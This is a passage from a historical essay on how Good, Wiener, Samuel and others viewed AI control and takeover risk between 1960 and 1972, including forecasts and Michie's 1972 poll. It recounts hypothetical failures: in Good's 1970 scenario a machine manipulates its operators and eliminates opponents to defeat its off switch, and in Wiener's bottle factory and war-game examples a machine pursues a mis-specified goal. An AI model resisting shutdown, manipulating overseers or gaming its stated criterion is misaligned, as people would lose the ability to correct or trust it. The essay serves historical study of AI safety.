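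Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War, as Good himself later did. The dates fit, since Good gave the first of the talks in Los Angeles in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat also mentions President Kennedy's assassination, but that came seven months after Good finished his first draft. If nuclear war looked likely within a few decades, a dangerous machine that might prevent it could seem the smaller risk. This is a reasonable guess at Good's thinking, though he does not mention nuclear weapons as a reason for haste in the paper.

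Good tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good used this sum as a unit, the "keynes". He suggested that the machine might be worth a million keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value might be negative. He thought people might spend at most about £100 million on it. That is a billionth of the supposed benefit, so if the value were positive, the project would be worth trying even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

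But the same arithmetic also supports safety research. Suppose the machine has a 60% chance of being worth a million keynes and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the bad outcome to the good one would be worth 20,000 keynes, far more than anyone would have spent on the machine itself. Good noted in a single sentence that the stakes were huge and that the machine's value could be positive or negative, but he did not draw this conclusion in 1965.

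Good later changed his mind about the opening. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

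Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is fair for the opening sentence but less so for Good's views as a whole, since he had written about extermination in 1959. His view of international rivalry changed more. In 1962 he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit, deciding to join together, and perhaps bringing about world government. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where he had worked, reprinted the opening of Good's paper with "survival" unchanged, but that is weak evidence of what he believed by then. The note came more than thirty years too late to influence anyone in the 1960s.

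### What Turing and Good left out

Neither man gave other researchers a problem to work on. Turing mentioned the off switch in passing and did not ask whether a clever machine might stop people from using it. Good went a little further. In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also wrote that the machines should be "properly motivated". He answered the objection that machines have no feelings, and so no motives, by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives. His reply meets the objection well but gives no method for choosing or checking a machine's motives.

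The 1965 paper has a fairly detailed plan for training a machine by reward and punishment, in which a connection that had contributed to a success would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger. Good did not ask what aims the machine would have after this training, or how its teachers could find out. He came closest in a note to the 1962 essay, where he said that an important question was when a machine should reinforce itself. A machine that gives itself rewards might learn to collect them without doing the work, but the only example Good discussed was a machine that sorts objects into classes.

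Burden and colleagues attribute the lack of progress in this period partly to the absence of a formal framework. Later researchers found one in decision theory and Bayesian statistics, which describes how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. That explanation doesn't fit Good very well, because he already had many of the tools that people later used on the control problem. He was a committed Bayesian, and a few pages after the condition about docility he discussed Bayes' theorem and the definition of rationality as maximising expected utility. But he used them to explain how a machine might recognise words.

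By 1970 Good was taking the danger more seriously. In an article on the future of computers, which Muehlhauser quotes, he explained why an off switch might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should watch that of politicians.

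Good also now argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon was worth discussing, because the effects, good or bad, would be so large. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers, but nobody started one before the 1990s. He also hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He still had no method for reading a machine's motives, but he had described a specific way control could fail, which neither he nor Turing had done before.

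### Science fiction and the paper's first ten years

Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and he was mostly right. The three works he cited in support of the intelligence explosion were all his own. He could also have cited Turing and the warning Wiener gave in 1960. John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first computers, had said in a 1949 lecture that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". But von Neumann was discussing how machines might reproduce and did not mention control.

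Writers outside science had been describing machines beyond human control for a century. In 1863 Samuel Butler argued that machines were becoming humanity's successors and that people should destroy every one of them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) ended with robots killing everyone but a single survivor. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a thinking machine works on designing a better one and advances faster as it improves, the process Good called an intelligence explosion thirty years later. The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, which they carry out by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

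Williamson, a novelist, had thought harder about what could go wrong with a machine's aims than Good had in 1965. But a researcher who raised the subject risked sounding like a novelist too. Good wrote that his remarks might seem fanciful to some readers but were "very real and urgent" to him.

Much of the early interest in Good's ideas came from science fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the film with Kubrick, presented Good's argument to a mass readership in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (December 1968). He quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time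 people might be the other animals. He also quoted Good's line that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but left out the condition that the machine be docile.

Good was not quite the only one of the forecasters to mention control. In the same article, Clarke quoted a 1966 passage in which Marvin Minsky called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky gave the problem of control only half a sentence, leaving open whether people could keep some sort of control, "assuming that we would want to". Even so, the passage goes well beyond his dated forecasts.

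Clarke observed that few if any studies of computers' effects on society had addressed this. He thought the people involved had barely had time to think about the present, and that the obvious stupidity of existing computers gave everyone a false sense of security. But Clarke himself spent most of the article on unemployment, population and what people would do with their leisure.

In 1966 the writer Maxwell Cade developed the argument more fully. He wrote that a government with a superhuman machine would have to either restrict the machine's information and get worse advice, or in effect hand over control of the country. Cade expected governments to build such machines anyway, because a nation that took its machine's advice would soon dominate the rest. Muehlhauser includes the passage in his timeline but gives no sign that Cade had read Good.

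Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, discussed Good's paper in 1972. Two years later Julius Lukasiewicz reworked the paper's opening sentence in an essay called "The Ignorance Explosion". He wrote that the survival of man might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. He doubted that merely intelligent people could ever predict which would happen, but could not resist speculating.

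## What did Wiener warn of in 1960, and how did Samuel answer?

Turing and Good worried about machines more intelligent than people. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought machines could become dangerous well before they reached that point. He lectured on this danger to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, published a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960 and a reply by Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, on 16 September. Samuel was well placed to answer. An obituary in *AI Magazine*, *Arthur Samuel*, credits him with the best work on making computers learn from experience between 1949 and the late 1960s. Researchers were much more likely to notice a dispute in *Science* than a few pages by Good in a volume on computers.

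In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected every part of the obedience argument, which people were using to deny danger. He began with an attitude he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Many people took this to mean that a machine must always stay under human control, so that its makers could step in or change its policy whenever they liked. On that basis they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take over.

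### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener's main example was Samuel's checkers program. An opponent can learn to trick a machine that always plays in the same style, but Samuel's program changed its weights as it learned. Samuel knew how the program would set its weights but could not predict them, and it learned to beat him. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

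That was an overstatement. Samuel could lose a game to the program and still control it, since he could stop it whenever he liked and look up the weights it had set.

Wiener's argument about time was better. He accepted that people can perhaps eventually understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to stop the car. Suppose a machine makes one decision a second, and a person needs an hour to check each one. By the time the person finds a mistake in the first, the machine has made another 3,600, and some of them may depend on the mistake. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should improve as fast as the machines' performance.

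Wiener also explained why an off switch might not help. Turning off the power at strategic moments, which Turing had mentioned, works only if people can tell which moments are strategic. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are. Someone who has a working switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing may be just as helpless. Wiener was applying a standard principle of cybernetics, that a controller can correct only the errors it can measure.

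The danger Wiener described did not require a machine with human-level intelligence. He wrote that machines often outdid people at particular tasks without being more intelligent than those people, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking "for a long time at least". Some of his friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years (it took about 23), but he made no forecast of his own because he was no chess expert. So even someone who thought Simon's and Minsky's dates absurd could not dismiss Wiener's argument about speed for that reason. Disbelief can explain why people neglected superintelligence, but it less easily explains why they neglected a danger that Wiener saw in machines already on the way.

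### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's simplest case was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsellable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The machinery works perfectly throughout. The owner wanted profit but gave the factory the goal of output, which serves just as well as long as all the bottles sell. Suppose each bottle costs 4 cents to make and sells for 5, and customers buy 60,000 a day. A factory that makes 60,000 a day earns $600. One that makes 100,000 a day spends $4,000, takes in $3,000 and loses $1,000. After 180 days the owner has lost $180,000 and has 7.2 million spare bottles, though each day will seem a success if he looks only at the production figures.

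The same mistake could be much more serious in war. Wiener thought that people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use for this. A learning machine needs experience, but humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train one, so the machine would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. For instance, a machine trained on a game that gave points for enemy bases and took none away for lost cities would learn to sacrifice cities.

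Wiener saw the same pattern in old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that they cannot step in, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers still cite this passage. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to society, credits Wiener with tracing the danger to the difficulty of matching the machine's purpose to what people actually prefer. That is right, but it leaves out that Wiener asked for certainty about the purpose when people could no longer interfere. If the bottle factory's owner had checked the warehouse in the first week, he could have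 stopped the machine before its badly chosen goal ruined him.

The idea was at least ten years old by then. In 1949, *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on the coming machine age, but it turned down two drafts and did not publish the essay at the time. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the second draft, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

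The 1960 article has no method for choosing a purpose or checking it. It ends with a page about the scientist's own position. Wiener wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so scientists see only a small part of what their work leads to. He argued that believing knowledge is better than ignorance does not justify the "naive assumption" that it is best to rush ahead and use every new power as fast as possible. He asked scientists to use their full imagination to see where the new techniques might lead, but this gave them little practical guidance. Earlier in the article, though, he described the difficulty more precisely than Turing or Good did, by naming two fairly definite problems: how to state a goal so that it matches what people want, and how to follow a fast machine's reasoning in time to stop it.

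### The clever slave

Wiener's third case, a comparison with slavery, was weaker. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience. Clever Greek slaves, he supposed, must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He thought the machine takeover that Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines came to work at a higher psychological level. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he also compared machines to slaves that year in *Dimensions of Mind*, the proceedings of a philosophy conference in New York.

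But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, and he outwits his master to get what he wants. A machine might have no aims except the ones its makers gave it, and Wiener did not explain where any others would come from. More generously, the slave can be read as an illustration of the argument about understanding and time. A useful assistant has to choose many steps for itself, and a master who cannot follow those choices cannot really supervise them. Still, the passage sounds like a prediction of revolt, although the bottle factory example in the same four pages involves none.

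### Samuel's reply

Samuel called his answer a refutation. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He repeated the claim that Wiener had set out to disprove, that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. In his view, it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

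Samuel's reply is a good answer to Wiener's slave analogy. A checkers program has no ambitions or grudges of its own, unlike the genie in one of Wiener's stories, who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. Samuel was also right to hold people responsible, since talk of what machines "want" can excuse their owners too easily.

Samuel's obedience argument does not address the bottle factory example. He reasoned that because the machine follows its instructions and people wrote them, its intentions are human ones. It does not follow that the machine will do only what those people would want, which he needed to establish to show that it is safe. The factory follows the instructions its owner chose, and he is ruined anyway. It can even fail through the subsidiary intentions that Samuel allowed for. A program told to maximise output might work out that it should spend the cash reserve on glass, a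 possibility the owner never considered.

Samuel had come across a small version of this problem himself. If one sign had been wrong, his checkers program would have learned to lose its pieces while still following his instructions.

Other supporters of AI had good reason to dislike the obedience argument, because critics used it to argue that machines could never be intelligent. Paul Armer of RAND, who defended the field against such critics, rejected it, as Turing had in 1951. In a passage that Burck quotes, Newell and Simon described how a machine might surprise its makers. Several people, working independently, would add to a very large program over a long time. The program would take in a rich supply of information, choose each step based on what it had found, and change its rules with experience. Newell and Simon thought that at some point people would have to call it creative or redefine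 creativity.

Newell and Simon were thinking of symphonies and novels, but a machine that can surprise its makers with a symphony can also surprise them in other ways, and most surprises in a weapons system are unwelcome. The field's defenders could not consistently reject the obedience argument when critics used it to deny that machines could be intelligent, and then rely on it when someone warned of danger. Samuel was consistent, because he thought people supplied both the machine's cleverness and its purposes. Armer, Newell and Simon did not contradict themselves either, since they were not discussing danger in these passages. But given their view of machines, they could not share Samuel's reason for feeling safe.

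Samuel's final choice between magic and a mechanical human will would not have troubled Newell and Simon much either. Burck reports that they saw a person as no more and no less determinate than a computer, because genes provide the program at birth and the rest depends on experience.

The newspapers covered both sides, mostly as a story about machines taking over. Freethink reproduces one clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another that reported IBM experts saying electronic brains were no threat to man's world. This framing suited Samuel, because he had a convincing answer to fears of evil machines. He seems to have believed that answer himself, since he was still defending the same view more than twenty years later, although his employer, IBM, sold computers and had an obvious interest in calming the public.

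### Wiener in 1964

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about cybernetics and religion that won a National Book Award. He kept his favourite example, and cited Samuel's 1959 paper on checkers near the start. He defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and adjusts the rule to do better by a given criterion. In a game the criterion is easy to state, because the rules determine who has won, but in the bottle factory the criterion was wrong.

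In the book, Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against its own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom God made. Wiener argued that if God is all-powerful the contest is a sham, and that if the contest is real God might lose. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a creator on a small scale, and Samuel had already lost to his own checkers program. The comparison counters the idea that makers must stay superior to the things they make, but it does not show that they lose control of them. Wiener was again inferring a lot from a game of checkers. He left what he called the moral traps for the part of the book about people and machines working together, which he linked to the old legends of magic.

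Wiener was plainer in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before he died. Asked whether computers might one day get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it came from "intellectual laziness". People worshipped gadgets, he said, and wanted to leave their decisions to "Tin Mike". If they ended up less intelligent than their machines, that would be suicide, not assassination. He said that machines were certainly not learning more than people, and would not do so "for a long time, if ever". He estimated that people used computers intelligently in about 10% of cases.

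By 1964 Wiener had moved some way from the image of the clever slave. He blamed people almost as firmly as Samuel did, and he called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people handed everything to them. But he had not softened his warning about the stated goal. He told the magazine that anyone who trains a machine on war games must be sure that the criterion for winning is what they really want and not "a formalization" of it, or the computer might win the war technically and destroy everything. He said there were no experts in atomic war, because an expert is someone with experience. He also compared machines to magic, because they might give people what they asked for but would not tell them what to ask for.

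Wiener also suggested using machines to work out what would happen if somebody pushed the nuclear button in many different circumstances, and to show people when not to push it. Some people instead wanted machines that would indicate when to push it. Wiener's proposal would leave the choice of goal and the decision with people.

Wiener said that knowledge of the technology was irreversible, like Adam and Eve's, but that people had restrained technical advances before and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they had made it. In the same issue, however, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, said that stopping computers would be like stopping a river, and that the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow. He compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person. But Wiener's bottle maker was not irresponsible in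 any ordinary sense, since he asked for high productivity, as factory owners do.

### Samuel from 1962 to 1981

Samuel's view barely changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) opened the abstract by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He described AI as an attempt to give machines some of the problems that people should not have to solve themselves.

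Samuel explained his view at more length to Burck for the October 1964 *Fortune* article. He said that the computer's limits lay in people, because teaching a machine to be intelligent took a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the machine would end up with. His checkers program beat him, he said, only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

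Samuel meant this as reassurance, but it is very close to Wiener's reason for concern. If checking a move would take years, a person can understand it in principle and still be far too late to act. This matters little in checkers, where the worst outcome is a lost game.

Samuel also expected programs that would tell one machine how to design and build a more powerful one, the step on which Good based the intelligence explosion. Samuel saw no danger in this, because people would first have to show the machine how to proceed, and he believed that man, as the great originator, would stay on top. But people might have to show it only once. A machine that had learned to design better machines could presumably keep doing so without further instruction.

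Samuel admitted that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain and that it might act independently of them, which Burck calls an apparent exception. He thought this highly unlikely, and added that people could get closer to building such a machine only by understanding thought better, and that their power to control it would grow along with their understanding. Wiener had asked for the same thing in 1960, but as a condition that people would have to work to meet, whereas Samuel expected it to happen by itself.

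The machines that Samuel thought might act independently belonged to the type he expected to learn most widely. In his 1959 paper he had said that general-purpose learning machines would come from artificial networks of nerve cells. His obedience argument covered only the programs that people wrote line by line. He could dismiss the exception in 1964 because such networks seemed so far away, so his confidence depended partly on a forecast.

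By then, at least two others shared some of Wiener's concerns. Burck described a recent article in *Science* by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur L. Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, who warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything. They wanted people to work out more exactly what they wanted from machines before letting the machines act on human affairs. Burck thought their case was one-sided and based on supposition, though he conceded that only fools would not pause over it. He said military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. He also took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people would not overlook them, though it mainly showed that two people had noticed the danger.

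Samuel's last known comments on the matter date from March 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to review an older paper by Wiener. In Samuel (1981), *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but machines that could learn their own strategies and act beyond human correction were still rare, so Wiener's main argument had hardly been tested.

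In the covering letter to his drafts, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. In one draft he complained that people who followed Wiener were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also wrote that the latest developments, such as the promise of a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip, would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. That is an odd thing to say of fears that had turned out to be unjustified, because Samuel was conceding that the machines were becoming more like the ones Wiener had worried about.

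Samuel quoted with approval what Wiener had written about the machine in 1952, eight years before Samuel's reply, when Wiener thought the computer would always remain far simpler than the brain. Wiener wrote that its dangers were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In one draft Samuel added that this conclusion was still valid. He had therefore accepted the kind of danger that ruins the owner of the bottle factory, though he did not withdraw the word "paranoid".

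## Did researchers believe the forecasts?

Arthur Samuel felt safe partly because he thought machines with brain-like networks were very far off. According to the disbelief explanation, most of the field felt safe for much the same reason. This may be true of only some people. The few men who made the bold forecasts, their colleagues, and the outsiders who funded or criticised the research had different reasons to believe or doubt the forecasts.

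### The forecasters

In 1964 Simon still stood by his 1957 predictions, which suggests that he believed them. The deadline was three years off and chess programs were still weak, so if he had made the predictions only to attract attention, he could have quietly dropped them. He had little to gain by repeating them if he expected to be wrong. Burck reports that he also looked forward to computers solving countless problems too ill-structured for people. Pride may have played a part, however, and the predictions were about particular feats, not general intelligence.

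Minsky sounded just as convinced. He told readers in the same period that they were about to enter an era that would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines".

Researchers had a financial reason to exaggerate. In a 1982 magazine article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that when money for AI was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston did not say which years he meant. His remark is a reason to discount claims made to sponsors, but Simon made his 1957 predictions to operations researchers, whom he was not asking for money.

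It is harder to tell what McCarthy believed. If Moravec was right about the ten-year aim of the Stanford project, McCarthy was very confident in 1963. His joke about five to 500 years, which Minsky took up, suggests he was very unsure. When McCarthy told it to a reporter in 1977, he added that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

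McCarthy was already using the joke's range in April 1972, before the press reported it, which makes Minsky's claim to have agreed with the range around 1970 somewhat more believable. But 1972 is nine years after the Stanford project began, and the joke is weak evidence of what either man expected in 1960.

The range is also less sceptical than it sounds. Someone who gives such a wide range probably thinks that 5 to 10 years is roughly as likely as 10 to 20, or 20 to 40, and so on. On that reading, McCarthy gave the machine about a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50. If he instead thought every year between the fifth and the five-hundredth equally likely, the chance within 20 years was only 3% (15 years out of 495). A 30% chance would not have justified ignoring the consequences.

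McCarthy was more explicit in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo about the state of the field for a meeting on military funding. He wrote that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can, only faster and more reliably, and he thought the evidence for this had barely changed in twenty years. But he also thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project with a good chance of producing such a machine by a given date. He compared the difficulty to that of designing, from DNA, an artificial animal that would breed true. Writing about government support gave him a strong reason to promise a date, so his refusal was probably candid.

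In the same memo, McCarthy called progress in theory "disappointingly slow", which suggests that he had once expected more. In 2006 he said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were close to Simon's and Minsky's. He also quotes Daniel Crevier's history of the field, which says that the older researchers realised only gradually, during the 1970s, how unrealistic their schedule had been. This implies that they had believed in the schedule when they proposed it.

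This evidence is weaker than a diary or private letter from 1960 would be. But it fairly consistently suggests that the researchers meant what they said, and that they later lost confidence in the dates they had predicted but not in the machines.

### Their colleagues

Most people in the field published no forecast, and those who talked about the future disagreed. Burck found that AI researchers argued "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do, and even about what they had already done. At the 1961 panel where Minsky offered his bets, Shannon described a chart by a mathematician friend, Ed Moore, that arranged computer scientists in a line by how closely they thought computers resembled the brain. The line ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly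 towards the believers' end.

Even so, Shannon doubted that existing computers were the right kind of machine. They did one small operation at a time, and one wrong connection could stop them, whereas the brain did many things at once and could survive a good deal of damage. He suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a new type of computer, which would be very hard to invent.

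Two years later Shannon also gave one of the clearest examples of someone dismissing the danger because he didn't believe the forecasts. He asked what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over. Judging by the "I.Q. level" of existing machines and how hard it was to program anything general, he wrote, "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it. Shannon had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, so disbelief explains the attitude of at least one of the field's founders.

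The only known early poll of researchers on this question dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated when a computer would have the intelligence of an adult human, when AI would bring significant industrial benefits, and when AI and the study of the brain would contribute usefully to each other. They also judged how success would affect human intellectual and cultural life, and how great the risk was of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines.

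| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will computers reach adult human intelligence? | Within 20 years: 27%. In 20 to 50 years: 32%. In more than 50 years: 42% |
| What will happen to human intellectual and cultural life? | Most expected it to be richer, not to atrophy |
| How great is the risk of an eventual takeover? | About half said "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming" |

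The percentages come from Muehlhauser, who took them from a clearer table of the same results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). They add up to 101 because of rounding.

Michie said almost nothing about how he chose the 67. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says on its *Michie Survey* page that it is unclear whether he even ran the poll. Archival work has since mostly settled that question. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reports that Michie had already used the same questionnaire at a small conference in Italy in June 1972. But he may have sent the poll mainly to people he knew, or those most interested in the future may have been the most likely to reply.

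The answers on timing are also less precise than the percentages make them look. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years might have ticked 50. She counts 63 answers and puts the median at fifty years, a longer wait than the median in almost all the surveys of AI researchers taken between then and 2015. The typical respondent therefore expected human-level machines much later than Simon had predicted in 1960. But about one in four expected them by 1992, roughly the date Minsky had implied in 1967.

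The answers about a takeover fit less well with the explanation that researchers neglected the risk because they doubted the forecasts. About half of those who replied thought the risk was substantial or overwhelming, but only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23% must have thought the risk was serious even though they expected the machines to take more than 20 years.

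Michie did not report whether the people who gave the earliest dates were also the most worried, which would have directly tested whether disbelief kept people calm. Nor did he say what "substantial" meant. One person might have used it for a 10% chance and another for 60%, and an "ultimate" takeover could be centuries away. Ticking a box also requires no commitment. Even so, if most of the 67 answered, around thirty people in or near the field thought the danger was more than negligible, far more than had ever written about it.

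### From 1972 back to 1960

A poll taken in 1972 is only indirect evidence about 1960, because researchers had learned several discouraging lessons in between. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government stopped paying for translation research. Michie called the interpretation of language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". He also wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at walking about and handling objects, after a lifetime of practice they have never noticed, and so they assume these things are easy. He called research in robotics "a swift and certain cure" for that assumption.

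A poll in 1960 would probably have produced earlier dates, because researchers had not yet lost their early optimism. Good's forecasts give a rough idea of how much earlier, since his estimate of the wait grew by about a year for every year between 1962 and 1970. If the whole field's estimate had grown at that rate, the median of fifty years in 1972 would have been about 38 years in 1960, still nearly twice as long as Simon's twenty. This calculation relies on one man's forecasts, and the true median could easily have been 25 or 50 years.

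Grace doubts that the field was ever as optimistic as its reputation suggests. She notes that the standard collection of early predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980, and that people tend to be more optimistic in public statements than in surveys. She allows that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days. Some stayed optimistic for longer. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered "explosive growth" and a feeling that general intelligence could not be far off. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder.

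At most, then, the survey suggests that many ordinary researchers in 1960 probably did not expect human-level machines within twenty years. It cannot show that they thought such machines were impossible or harmless, and by 1972 a large minority clearly thought they were possible and could do harm.

### Critics and funders

Outside the field, disbelief was stronger and started earlier. Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists had responded to Turing's paper on thinking machines with denial. He blamed a habit of "primitive scientific induction", presumably meaning that they concluded machines could not think because only living things ever had.

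In 1961 Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book attacking the idea of machine intelligence. One of his main arguments used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements it cannot prove. Taube concluded that machines, which follow rules, could not be intelligent. But the theorem does not show that people escape the same limit, and Muehlhauser could not find Taube's answer to this obvious objection. Taube also argued that machines could not translate, because words in different languages do not match one for one and choosing between them takes intuition, which machines lack. He was right that machine translation was harder than its sponsors hoped, but he gave little reason to think it was impossible. He seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned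 to play checkers.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which he wrote for RAND in 1965. He argued that people do not usually solve problems by working through a list of possibilities. A chess master first notices that one part of the board looks promising, and only then works through the possible moves there. Programs of the day had nothing like this first step, so Dreyfus thought their early successes on simple problems were a poor guide to later progress.

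After reading the report, which he had expected to be weak, Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time, which made his argument sound more like Taube's than it was. AI researchers hardly responded, and in their few replies they often misrepresented him.

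Anyone persuaded by Taube would have thought it pointless to prepare for intelligent machines. Dreyfus's argument left open that a different kind of program might succeed, so it supported doubt about the dates but not permanent unconcern. Still, neither man had much reason to ask what an intelligent machine might do, because each was arguing that nobody was about to build one. Philosophers and other outside critics were natural people to raise the question of control, but the best-known of them were focused on whether the forecasts were right.

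Funders also had doubts, as the Rockefeller Foundation and IBM had shown in the 1950s. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill submitted an official review in 1972 urging the government to move money away from "building robots" and towards industrial and biomedical uses. Powell describes how the review threatened Michie's funding. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability".

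Doubt of this kind could deprive safety research of funding even if every forecaster was sincere. A sceptical sponsor might still pay for a chess program or a theorem prover, because the work could produce useful programming methods even if it never led to a thinking machine. A study of how to control a thinking machine has far fewer by-products. If it is useful only when the machine arrives within twenty years, a sponsor who puts the chance of that at 2% will value the study at a thirtieth of what someone who puts it at 60% would. Researchers would also have found such a study awkward to propose, because they would have had to warn that their machines might become too powerful to control, to a sponsor who already suspected them of exaggerating.

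Sponsors were willing to look decades ahead, though. RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected forecasts for the next fifty years from 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. The experts worked in six panels, each of which answered four rounds of questionnaires and saw a summary of the others' answers between rounds. Members of the automation panel took computers seriously. They thought that automation might cause serious social upheaval, and almost all of them accepted that it would need regulation by law. The study shows that there was a respectable way to study the dangers of machines in 1964, at least for upheavals that did not depend on machines thinking for themselves.

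### The silence of the believers

A lack of money explains why nobody set up a laboratory to study the control of intelligent machines, but not why the forecasters wrote so little about the subject, since a few pages needed no grant. Wiener wrote his warning without one, and Good included his in a paper on other matters. Simon and Minsky had secure posts, a large audience and many opinions about the future. Whatever Shannon or the Rockefeller Foundation thought, Simon and Minsky expected the machines within their working lives, and that should have been enough to make them ask what would happen once the machines arrived.

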